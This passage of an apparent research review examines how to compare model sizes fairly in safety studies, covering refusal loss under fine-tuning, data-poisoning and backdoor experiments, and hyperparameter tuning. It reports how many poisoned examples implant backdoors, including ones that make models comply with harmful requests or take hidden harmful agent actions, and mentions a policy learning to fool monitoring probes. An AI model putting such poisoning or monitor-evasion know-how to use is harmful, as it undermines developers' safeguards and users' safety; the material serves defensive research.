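Each new feature reduces the error but is also disturbed by the noise. For a strong feature, the benefit can outweigh the harm. Once new features are weaker than 2dγ², each one makes the noisy network worse, and since later features are weaker still, more pretraining never reverses this. If 2dγ² is 0.5, for example, a feature of strength 0.4 raises the loss by at least 0.04. Larger noise raises the threshold, so the damage starts earlier, much as it did with a higher fine-tuning rate in the experiments.

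### Is it size or tokens per parameter?

Springer and colleagues didn't see catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, whereas in OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion. If the onset depends on the total number of tokens, this is evidence that larger models are more resistant to overtraining. But it may depend on the number of tokens per parameter, which was only 430 for the 7B model, compared with 2,500 for the 1B model when the problem began. In that case, a 7B model would need around 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Llama-3-8B, at 1,900 tokens per parameter, is already fairly close to it. Testing both OLMo models at the same token count can't settle which explanation is right, because their ratios of tokens to parameters differ sevenfold.

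The Qwen results are ambiguous in the same way, because Ji and colleagues don't say how much text each model saw. If all three saw the same amount, the 7B model had a fourteenth as many tokens per parameter as the 0.5B model, yet its score fell faster. That is the opposite of what overtraining would predict if the sensitivity it causes depends on this ratio. If the larger models saw more text, size and pretraining data increased together, and the results can't separate their effects.

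Ji and colleagues seem to disagree with Springer and colleagues about whether pretrained behavior survives fine-tuning or is damaged by it, but the TinyLlama and OLMo results could have the same cause. If longer pretraining makes a model's outputs more sensitive to any change in its weights, fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate will change a later checkpoint more. That would explain why the positive behavior Ji and colleagues had just added disappears sooner when they train a later checkpoint on negative examples, and why its performance on general text suffers more when Springer and colleagues train it on mathematics. Neither result would then require a separate tendency for models to return to their pretrained behavior.

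Refusals may not behave like perplexity on web text. Springer and colleagues measured capability and found damage to knowledge built up over billions of tokens of pretraining. Refusals come from a much smaller amount of later training.

### Losing refusals through ordinary fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a chat model on harmless data, for example to improve its answers to questions in their field, and the fine-tuned model refuses fewer harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to study remedies, but first had to ask how reliable the measurements were. Because computing is expensive, they write, experiments "are usually conducted just once with a fixed parameter setting", and researchers have generally not explored the effect of the learning rate.

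Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, five times each with different random seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, but the results also differed between seeds. In the most extreme case, after four epochs on one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. That is a difference of about 40 requests with the same model, data and settings, although some of it came from randomness in generating the answers.

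Researchers who trained one run at each size could easily mistake a gap like that for an effect of size. Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of training for longer. According to Fraser and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues (2024) found that harm generally rose with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own runs, harm rose or stayed level. They used a single learning rate, 2e-5, so their results don't show how much the effect of more epochs depends on the rate.

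Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions harmed its safety much less than training it on answers that people had written. So the loss of safety seems to depend on how new the data are to the model. This complicates any comparison of sizes, because the same dataset can be closer to what a large model would have written than to what a small one would, and so may disturb the two models by different amounts.

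### Cautious learning rates

In *DataRx* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues made the missing comparison of learning rates, though only for models of about the same size. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B chat models on seven tasks, at learning rates of 2e-5 and 2e-4, and measured the share of harmful prompts that succeeded before and after fine-tuning. The higher rate caused a substantially larger loss of safety in all three models and on most of the tasks. It also generally gave better task accuracy, so an ordinary customer has a good reason to choose it.

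Previous work had concluded that customers who fine-tuned on harmless data were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that this work may have underestimated the risk because it used cautious learning rates and models that were safer to begin with. Before fine-tuning, harmful prompts from one benchmark succeeded 9.5% of the time against their Qwen model, 12.75% against Llama and 65.5% against Mistral. Mistral became much less safe even at the lower learning rate.

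A model's starting success rate also limits how much that rate can increase. Mistral's can rise by at most 34.5 points before reaching 100%, while Qwen's can rise by 90.5. If models of two sizes start at different levels, the safer one has more room to get worse, and comparing increases could make it look more fragile for that reason alone.

Tuning the learning rate for the task would not make such a comparison fair either. When Springer and colleagues searched for the rate that worked best on the new task, general ability often suffered, and here the rate that was better for the task was usually worse for safety. Suppose a team compares refusals after tuning the learning rate for task accuracy at each model size. If the best rate is high at 8B and low at 70B, the 70B model will seem to retain its safety training better. Testing several rates at each size and plotting refusals against accuracy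 would show whether the larger model keeps more of its refusals at the same accuracy.

### Training on refusals can weaken them too

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) included more than one model size in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and had OpenAI's o1-mini answer them. They then fine-tuned smaller models on its safe answers rather than on ordinary task data, hoping the smaller models would learn to answer safely too. They used LoRA for two epochs at a learning rate of 2e-4, choosing both values after testing alternatives.

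The models became easier to jailbreak. These are the increases in the share of 3,150 test prompts that succeeded:

| Family | Smaller model | Increase, points | Larger model | Increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama-3-8B | 1.4 | Llama-2-13B | 8.4 |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-2B | 16.6 | Gemma-3-12B | 6.8 |
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | Qwen3-14B | 0.9 |

The increase for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant when they repeated the training with other seeds, but those for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B were.

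Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame much of the damage on the content of the answers. Another model classified a third of o1-mini's answers as careful discussions close to the edge of something harmful, rather than plain refusals. Training without these answers did less harm and made two of the models safer than before. The training settings may also have contributed. All three smaller models got worse at school mathematics, by 5 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that training disturbed more than their handling of harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count this kind of forgetting among the likely causes.

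Family seems to matter more than size in these results. The three larger models are all between 12B and 14B, yet their increases range from 0.9 to 8.4 points. The larger model showed worse damage than the smaller one in the Llama family and milder damage in the other two. However, the larger Llama model is from an older generation than the smaller Llama, and the larger Gemma is from a newer generation than the smaller Gemma, so those pairs differ in much more than size.

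Only the Qwen pair is a reasonably clean comparison. Both models belong to the same generation and were trained by distillation. The 14B model lost nearly two points less safety than the 8B one, a difference well above the variation between seeds at 8B (a standard deviation of about 0.3). But the larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one.

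## Data poisoning: a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples

Researchers who compare model sizes also have to decide how much data of each kind to train each model on. In data poisoning research, that decision largely determines whether larger models look more vulnerable.

In a poisoning attack, someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data to teach it something its developers did not intend. The attack often creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the prompt. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so they want to know how much poisoned text an attack needs and whether that amount grows with model size.

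A data poisoning experiment can fix the poisoned data as a share of the training data or as a number of examples. Larger models usually train on more text, so a fixed share gives them more poisoned examples, while a fixed number makes up a smaller share of their data.

### A near-constant number of documents

Early pretraining studies fixed the share of the data that was poisoned. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data in its main experiments and found that one simple attack still worked at 0.001%. But it trained every model on the same number of tokens, so models with the same share of poisoned data also had the same number of poisoned examples, and comparing model sizes couldn't show which of the two mattered.

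In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at each size. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

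With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The rest of the table follows from that figure:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents that would match the 600M model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
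| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model hardly depends on its size. In the same training runs, the 13B model looks about 22 times more vulnerable than the 600M model if poisoning is measured as a share of the training data, because a share 22 times smaller is enough to compromise it.

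A team that fixed the share of poisoned data would probably have reported a strong trend toward greater vulnerability in larger models. At 0.001% of the tokens, the 600M model would get about 70 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed, while the 13B model would get about 1,500. The attack would fail on the small model and succeed on the large one, even if it required the same number of documents for both.

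For an attacker, the number of poisoned examples is a more natural measure than their share of the data. Someone who can publish a few hundred web pages can do so whatever the size of the model trained on them. Anthropic similarly argues that a fixed percentage of a large corpus implies a volume of poisoned content that would probably never exist. It also limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behavior.

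### Two effects that could cancel

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, as developers do. A flat result could therefore mean that neither matters, or that they pull in opposite directions. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, while more clean data may dilute the poison. Let n* be the number of poisoned documents an attack needs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and suppose that

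$$n^{*} \propto N^{-a} D^{\,b}$$

Here a measures how much size helps the attack, and b measures how much clean data hinders it. With D = 20N, this becomes

$$n^{*} \propto N^{\,b-a}$$

so the four main model sizes reveal only the difference between b and a. To get at b separately, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that b is small, though only over a fourfold range of data and at the two smallest sizes.

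The term "near-constant" is also imprecise. At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the number required could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. If that number follows a power law in model size, the exponent could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3 over the 22-fold range tested. The training curves narrow this somewhat, because the backdoor appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents at every size, most clearly in the runs with 500.

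### Varying the ratio with the model held fixed

Keeping the model the same and changing only the data gives a cleaner test of whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9B Pythia model from its halfway point, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned to create a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, and very little on how much clean text it had seen alongside them.

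The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when a batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and packing the same examples into fewer batches produces fewer of those updates. If so, the number of examples is partly a stand-in for the number of training steps that contain them.

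The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The formula they fitted to these runs predicts that a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

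They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, using the language-switching backdoor. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate made a larger difference than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

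A comparison that uses the same number of poisoned examples at every model size could still show a false trend if the learning rate differed between sizes. In pretraining, learning rates usually fall as models grow. If a lower rate also makes poisoning harder there, Souly and colleagues' finding of no trend with size could hide a real increase in vulnerability. Their Pythia experiments are some evidence against this, because implanting the backdoor took roughly the same number of poisoned batches at the model's original learning rates as at one low rate.

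In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that the count also matters for a more complex behavior, in which an agent takes a hidden harmful action. They fine-tuned one 4B Qwen model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. This is many more than Souly and colleagues needed in their fine-tuning runs, which suggests that the number required depends heavily on the behavior or the training setup.

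Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were within 0.007 of each other. Matching models on training loss, which looked promising for emergent misalignment, would not have made these runs comparable.

### Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5B to 72B parameters, on 5,000 examples each. They poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the examples, which is 0 to 100 examples. Because the total was fixed, each percentage meant the same number of poisoned examples at every model size.

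The training settings were also fixed. Bowen and colleagues used LoRA with a default rank of 16, a learning rate of 5e-5 that fell to zero over the run, and batches of 4 for five epochs, which makes 6,250 steps. They scored each model after every epoch and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then regressed this change on the logarithm of the number of parameters, while adjusting for model series and poisoning rate:

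| Poisoned data | Effect of size after 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.037 (p = 0.033) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) |
| Political bias | 0.021 (p = 0.402) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 0.017 (p = 0.175) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger ended up about 0.15 points higher on the 0-to-1 harmful-request scale. For political bias, the effect of size was not significant after one epoch but was significant after the fifth, so a team's finding would have depended on when it stopped training.

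Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend, with its larger versions generally learning less from the harmful requests and the political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation could be responsible, or that the 2B model was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the effect of size was significant for all three datasets at every epoch, except for insecure code after the first. One family's post-training may therefore have obscured a trend in the others.

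The fixed recipe may confound the comparison between sizes. Its learning rate was one-twentieth of the 1e-3 that O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA at every size. At a low rate, models that learn slowly may still have much left to learn when the run ends. More epochs didn't close the gap between sizes, but the learning rate was falling throughout, so the later epochs gave the small models less chance to catch up.

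Bowen and colleagues also argue that LoRA approximately preserves the proportion of trainable parameters across models. But a fixed rank trains a smaller proportion of the parameters in wider models, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. The larger models in Bowen and colleagues' study therefore learned more even though a smaller proportion of their parameters was trained.

### Whether the two results conflict

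The two studies mostly answer different questions. Bowen and colleagues held the data fixed and changed the model, so they estimated roughly a. Souly and colleagues changed the model and the clean data together, so their main experiment estimated b − a. Their fine-tuning runs did not compare sizes of the same model. It could be true both that larger models need fewer poisoned examples on a fixed dataset and that the number needed stays about the same when models and datasets grow together.

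The two sets of results are still in some tension. If clean data barely dilutes the poison and larger models learn it more readily, larger models should need fewer poisoned documents in pretraining. Souly and colleagues consider the results compatible as long as extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly. The document counts they tested were also widely spaced, so they could have missed a modest fall in the number needed.

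The models also differed in their prior training. Bowen and colleagues' models had already been through safety training, and one explanation they propose for the effect of size is that fine-tuning removes this training more easily from larger models. To test this, they suggest checking whether the effect is stronger for harmful than for harmless behavior. The explanation would not apply to a model pretrained from scratch, which has no safety training to remove.

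### Follow-ups that fix the share

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave them all the same clean post-training. As in Bowen and colleagues' study, both the share and the number of poisoned examples were the same at every size. For one type of trigger, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model.

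That is strong evidence of a trend under this design, but all the models were trained on the same amount of data, so the smaller ones saw more tokens per parameter. The smallest, with 0.6B parameters, saw about 167 tokens per parameter, and the largest saw 25. Springer and colleagues found that heavily pretrained models change more during fine-tuning, which might be why the 0.6B model lost more of its backdoor in post-training. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

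*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite after post-training. The study trained models from 65M to 1.3B parameters to prefer one named entity over another by poisoning fixed shares of their training tokens. Before fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every size. After the same instruction fine-tuning, the 65M model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709M and 1.3B models kept less than 15%. If larger models learn faster from any data, identical clean fine-tuning would erase more of the poison in them. A planted preference may also be easier to overwrite than a backdoor.

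There may be no single trend with model size. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor at sizes from 1B to 70B and found no consistent pattern. A backdoor that removed refusals worked well at 8B and 12B but poorly at 4B and below. Another that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly at 1B and 4B but mostly failed on Llama-3.1-8B.

### When the share does matter

The number of poisoned examples predicts better than their share of the data whether a model learns a backdoor. But in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the share affected whether the harmful behavior stayed hidden without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

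The share is also the natural measure of damage to a model's general ability. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, poisoned and clean models had the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = C\,\varepsilon^{k}$$

where ε is the poisoned share and k is a fitted exponent. Both C and k changed during training. When Halder and colleagues compared sizes at one chosen training length, both rose with model size.

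Under this law, the share of data that researchers choose to poison can reverse the trend across model sizes. In an invented example, C = 1 and k = 1 for a small model, and C = 2 and k = 1.3 for a large one. With 1% of the data poisoned, perplexity rises by 1% in the small model and 0.5% in the large one. With 20% poisoned, it rises by 20% and 25%. The curves cross at a share of about 10%, so a study that tested only one share would miss the reversal.

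### Three ways to give every model the same safety data

The same choice arises with data that developers add on purpose, such as examples of refusals. "The same safety data at every size" could mean an equal number of distinct examples, an equal share of the training mix, or an equal number of passes over the examples. Let n be the number of distinct safety examples, E the number of passes over them, and T the total number of examples processed in training, counting repeats. The safety share is then

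$$s = \frac{nE}{T}$$

If T is the same at every size, as in Bowen and colleagues' study, all three can be equal at once. If a larger model trains on more data, at least one has to change. In this invented case, T grows tenfold:

| What stays equal | Distinct safety examples | Passes | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, for reference | 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| Large model, equal examples and passes | 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
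| Large model, equal share and passes | 10,000 | 2 | 1% |
| Large model, equal examples and share | 1,000 | 20 | 1% |

If the large model refuses fewer harmful requests when both models get the same number of safety examples and passes over them, its size could be responsible, or the safety data may have been too small a part of its training mix. If it refuses more when the share of safety data and the number of passes are equal, it also had ten times as many safety examples to learn from, which could also explain the difference. Twenty passes over the same 1,000 examples could teach it to recognise those requests without improving its behavior on new ones.

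Models of different sizes can learn different amounts from the same number of passes over the data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples at every model size from 770M to 11B parameters. The 3B model's error rate was more than double that of the 770M model, and larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach a given error rate. The gap between model sizes can therefore depend on how many passes the models have made when researchers compare them.

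The finding that the count matters more than the share may not carry over to safety data. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Refusal examples, however, compete with large amounts of data that teach the model to help with similar requests. Souly and colleagues' attempts to remove backdoors are consistent with this difference. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples that trained against the planted behavior cut the attack's success rate below 30%, whereas in the 6.9B Pythia model, the rate declined only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and training methods differed. A direct test would vary the number of safety examples and the amount of helpfulness data separately at each model size.

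## Which comparison is fair for which question

Two poisoning studies can both be careful and still disagree about size, if one fixes the share of poisoned data and the other fixes the number of poisoned documents. They describe different attackers. The four ways to set up a comparison of model sizes also answer different questions:

| Question | Design | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if we use our current recipe on a larger model? | Fixed-recipe comparison | 15 |
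| How safe could a competent developer make each size? | Per-size tuning | 90 |
| Does the same amount of training do more harm to a larger model? | Matched comparison | 15 |
| Does the effect of size depend on the training settings? | Grid design | 225 |

The last column assumes five model sizes, five learning rates, three KL penalties and three random seeds, so a grid needs 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 runs. For per-size tuning, researchers try each of the 15 combinations of settings once at each size, then train the best one three times. A matched comparison needs no more runs than a fixed recipe, because researchers can match saved checkpoints afterwards.

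### The same recipe at every size

Comparing model sizes under a fixed recipe suits a developer who plans to train the next model just like the last one. The comparison is also hard to bias by accident, because nobody tunes the settings, so no size can get more tuning than another.

Reusing a learning rate at a new model size without searching again sometimes does little harm. O'Neill and colleagues found one LoRA learning rate nearly optimal from 0.6B to 32B parameters. They also used it without any search on mixture-of-experts models with 80B and 235B parameters, and loss mostly kept falling with size. But when they fine-tuned all the weights of the 80B model, their first learning rate was 2.6 times what their own formula recommended, and full fine-tuning matched LoRA only after they lowered it.

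The objection is that a training recipe usually suits the model size it was developed on. DeepSeek trained its 7B DeepSeekMath model with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped significantly when the same coefficient was used on a 1.5B model. Both teams used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, but DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and the 1.5B experiments sampled at most 8. The result is a reason to be careful about copying recipes, but because the number of samples also differed, it is only weak evidence about the effect of size.

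One safeguard is to run the whole comparison twice, once with a recipe tuned on the smallest model and once with a recipe tuned on the largest. This takes 30 runs instead of 15, plus the two searches. In the invented example from the start, where size made no real difference, the two recipes would have shown opposite trends, and the researchers would have known not to trust either.

### Different settings for different sizes

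Competent developers adjust training settings to the size of the model, as the Tülu 3 team did when it lowered its learning rates for the 70B model. Tuning settings separately for each size follows this practice and prevents the effect of an unsuitable setting from being mistaken for an effect of size.

The same problem arises when people compare training methods. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) searched learning rates separately for every condition to remove this confound, and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

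In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that borrowed learning rates had created a false gap between two training methods. They trained 400M-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.06 percentage points on one of their two models. They then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate. The original rate had lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points, but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At the newly chosen rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, which was small enough to count as equivalent under a standard they had set in advance. A borrowed learning rate that suits one model size better than another could create a false gap between sizes in the same way.

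The weakness of per-size tuning is that researchers must decide what counts as the best setting and how hard to search for it, and either decision can produce a trend with size.

### Best at what?

Mahadik and colleagues scored their DPO models on chat quality and on fixed benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. At 4B, the best learning rate was 4e-7 for chat and 2e-6 for the fixed benchmarks, a fivefold difference.

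They also tested validation loss as a target for choosing settings, since it takes little compute to measure. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting tried and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat and 0.50 on the fixed benchmarks. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one tried for chat.

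Validation loss was an unreliable tuning target, and more so at some model sizes than at others. The average correlation between low validation loss and good chat scores was −0.19 at 0.6B, 0.50 at 1.7B, 0.37 at 4B, 0.16 at 8B and 0.47 at 14B. A team that tuned every size on validation loss would therefore tune some sizes much better than others. For supervised fine-tuning, however, O'Neill and colleagues found that lower validation loss went with better task quality when the model, dataset and recipe stayed the same, though they warn against using it to compare model families.

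Tuning on the wrong dataset can be just as misleading. Mahadik and colleagues took the best shared setting at each size on one preference dataset and checked how it ranked on another. Its regret was 0 at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B, and 1 at both 8B and 14B. A team that tuned carefully at every size and then reused those settings on new data could therefore handicap its largest models most. Each setting was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

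Safety researchers mainly have to choose between tuning the training settings for helpfulness and tuning them for the safety score. Most customers who fine-tune a model want it to do their task well, so tuning for the task shows what will happen to safety in ordinary use. But the best settings for the task may be bad for safety, as *DataRx* found with higher learning rates.

Tuning for the safety score shows how safe a model could be, but it can select useless models. In a study of fine-tuning that erodes refusals, the safest learning rate is close to zero, because the model then learns almost nothing. In a study of training a model to refuse, the highest-scoring model might refuse everything. A single score can miss this kind of problem. Almost all of Alderete and colleagues' classifiers beat a prompted 8B model on test data like their training data, but they flagged 27 to 66% of harmless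 prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2 to 3% for the 8B model.

One solution is to set a minimum level of helpfulness and choose the safest setting that reaches it for each model. A 1B model may need its most aggressive settings to reach a level that a 70B model reaches easily, so it's worth checking whether the trend holds at a lower minimum.

### Searching harder at one size

Suppose that the settings make no difference at all, and that measured failure rates vary only through noise with standard deviation σ. The best of several trials will still look better than the average, and the expected advantage grows with the number of trials:

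| Trials | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage of the best | 0 | 0.85σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 1.87σ |

If σ is 2 percentage points and every model has a true failure rate of 10%, we would expect a 1B model with 20 trials to show 6.3% and a 70B model with three trials to show 8.3%. The small model looks safer only because its trials took less compute, so more of them could be run.

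When comparing model sizes, it is fairer to give each size the same number of tuning trials than the same compute budget. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for optimizers, recommends equal computational budgets for tuning, which is sensible for comparing two optimizers on one model. Across sizes, that rule would favor small models. If compute per trial is proportional to model size, a 1B model gets 70 trials for every trial at 70B, and the best of 70 trials has an expected advantage of about 2.4σ over a single trial.

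Keeping the best of an equal number of trials at each model size still biases the comparison if scores are noisier at one size than at another. In Tülu 3, scores varied much more between seeds at 70B than at 8B, and a rough calculation suggests that keeping the best run raised the score by about 1.3 points at 70B and 0.15 points at 8B.

Researchers can remove the luck involved in picking the best-scoring setting by retraining that setting with new seeds and scoring it on test prompts not used to choose it. Alderete and colleagues first searched LoRA's learning rates on their test set and saw gains of 1.04 to 1.34 points. They calculated that picking the best rate on that set could by itself produce a gain of 1.03 points, and moved the search to separate validation data.

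A long search also finds settings that really are better, and new seeds don't remove that advantage. In one of Alderete and colleagues' main results, training a LoRA model to write a reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points over training on the verdict alone. They acknowledge that part of this gain may reflect "an undertuned baseline". The verdict-only model scored 1.67 points higher when they halved its learning rate, but they did not retrain the other model at the lower rate. If the lower rate would not have helped that model, the real gain is about 2.3 points.

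### Lessons from comparing optimizers

People who compare optimizers have argued about fair tuning for years. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi and colleagues (2019) chose a separate search range for each optimizer, rejecting the idea that fairness means using the same range for all. They set each range after a broad first search, then checked that the best values were not at its edge. Sometimes they had chosen badly and had to search again. They concede that the effort behind such choices is hard to quantify, because first guesses draw on experience.

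If the best learning rates for 1B and 70B models are far apart, the two sizes need different ranges of learning rates to try. But researchers usually have more experience with small models, so they are likely to guess the right range better for those.

Even for a single optimizer, results depend on the range of settings searched. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) defined narrow and broad search ranges for the same optimizer, with the narrow ranges entirely inside the broad ones. With unlimited trials, the broad ranges would do at least as well, but with a limited number, either could do better. Results also depend on the search method. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that random search may put too much weight on how sensitive an optimizer is to its settings. Random search could likewise underrate a model size that has excellent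 settings but few of them.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that the range of settings searched can change a conclusion. They repeated a well-known experiment in which an image classifier learned better with simple optimizers than with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The original search varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned one of those settings, a small constant called ε, all the optimizers did about equally well. Statistical tests could not reveal this problem, because they measure only the noise within a given search, not the effect of choosing a different one.

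One proposed remedy is to imagine a demon that wants to deceive the researcher and can run any hyperparameter search it likes within a fixed compute budget. The researcher should conclude that one method beats another only if the demon could not have produced the opposite result. This protects against contradictory conclusions within that budget, but it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true. A team comparing model sizes could apply the idea informally by asking whether any reasonable range of learning rates would have reversed the trend it found.

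### Comparing models after equal amounts of training

A matched comparison removes differences in how far training has moved each model. It worked well in Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation, where the two policies peaked after different numbers of steps but at almost the same KL divergence.

The same number of steps can also amount to very different amounts of training, depending on the learning rate. *PAIR* (2026) rewarded a policy using probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. At a learning rate of 3e-7, the policy did not learn to fool the probes within 500 steps. At four higher rates, the lowest of which was 1e-6, the reward reached its ceiling within 100 steps.

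The case against matching is that it can remove part of the effect of model size. In an invented example, a small and a large model each train for one pass over the same data. The small one ends at a KL divergence of 20 nats and fails a safety test 12% of the time, and the large one ends at 10 nats and fails 6% of the time. The small model also failed 6% of the time when it was at 10 nats, so size makes no difference when the models are matched on KL divergence. But a developer who runs one pass at each size will get half as many failures from the large model. If the large model ends at a lower KL divergence because it is large, matching removes that part of the effect, as Ho's adjustment for obesity may have removed part of the benefit of exercise.

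Matching models on one quantity can also make them differ on others. A 70B model might reach 80% accuracy on a task in 100 steps, while a 1B model might need 2,000. If long training is harmful in itself, the small model will look worse at equal accuracy. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal side effects, as Schreiber and Goldstein showed with their two versions of GPT-4o.

It helps to plot the safety measure against both KL divergence and task performance over the whole run, not just at one point. If the large model is worse on both plots, a difference in the amount of training is less likely to explain the gap.

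### Every combination

Only a grid shows directly whether the effect of size depends on the settings, as it depended on the number of RLHF steps in Ganguli and colleagues' admission test. A finished grid also lets researchers make the other three comparisons. They can compare sizes at the same setting, at the best setting for each size, or, if they recorded KL divergence, at the same KL divergence.

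The number of runs understates the compute needed. Suppose the five sizes are 1B, 3B, 10B, 30B and 100B, and that compute per run is proportional to size. One run at each size then takes 144 times as much compute as a single 1B run, and the 100B model accounts for 69% of that. The full grid takes as much compute as 6,480 runs at 1B, compared with 432 for the fixed recipe. Training only 9 of the 45 combinations of settings and seeds at 100B would lower the total to 2,880.

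But the researchers then have to guess which settings to keep at 100B, and results from smaller models may mislead them. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the setting that performed best at 1.7B had a regret of 1 at 4B.

Short runs of the target model worked better. At 4B, the setting that led after 30% of training was also the best at the end. Across all settings, the correlation between early and final rankings was 0.85 at 0.6B and 0.90 at 1.7B, but only 0.63 at 14B. Short runs can save a lot of compute, but using them will lead to the wrong choice of setting more often for the largest model, which could make that model look worse than it is.

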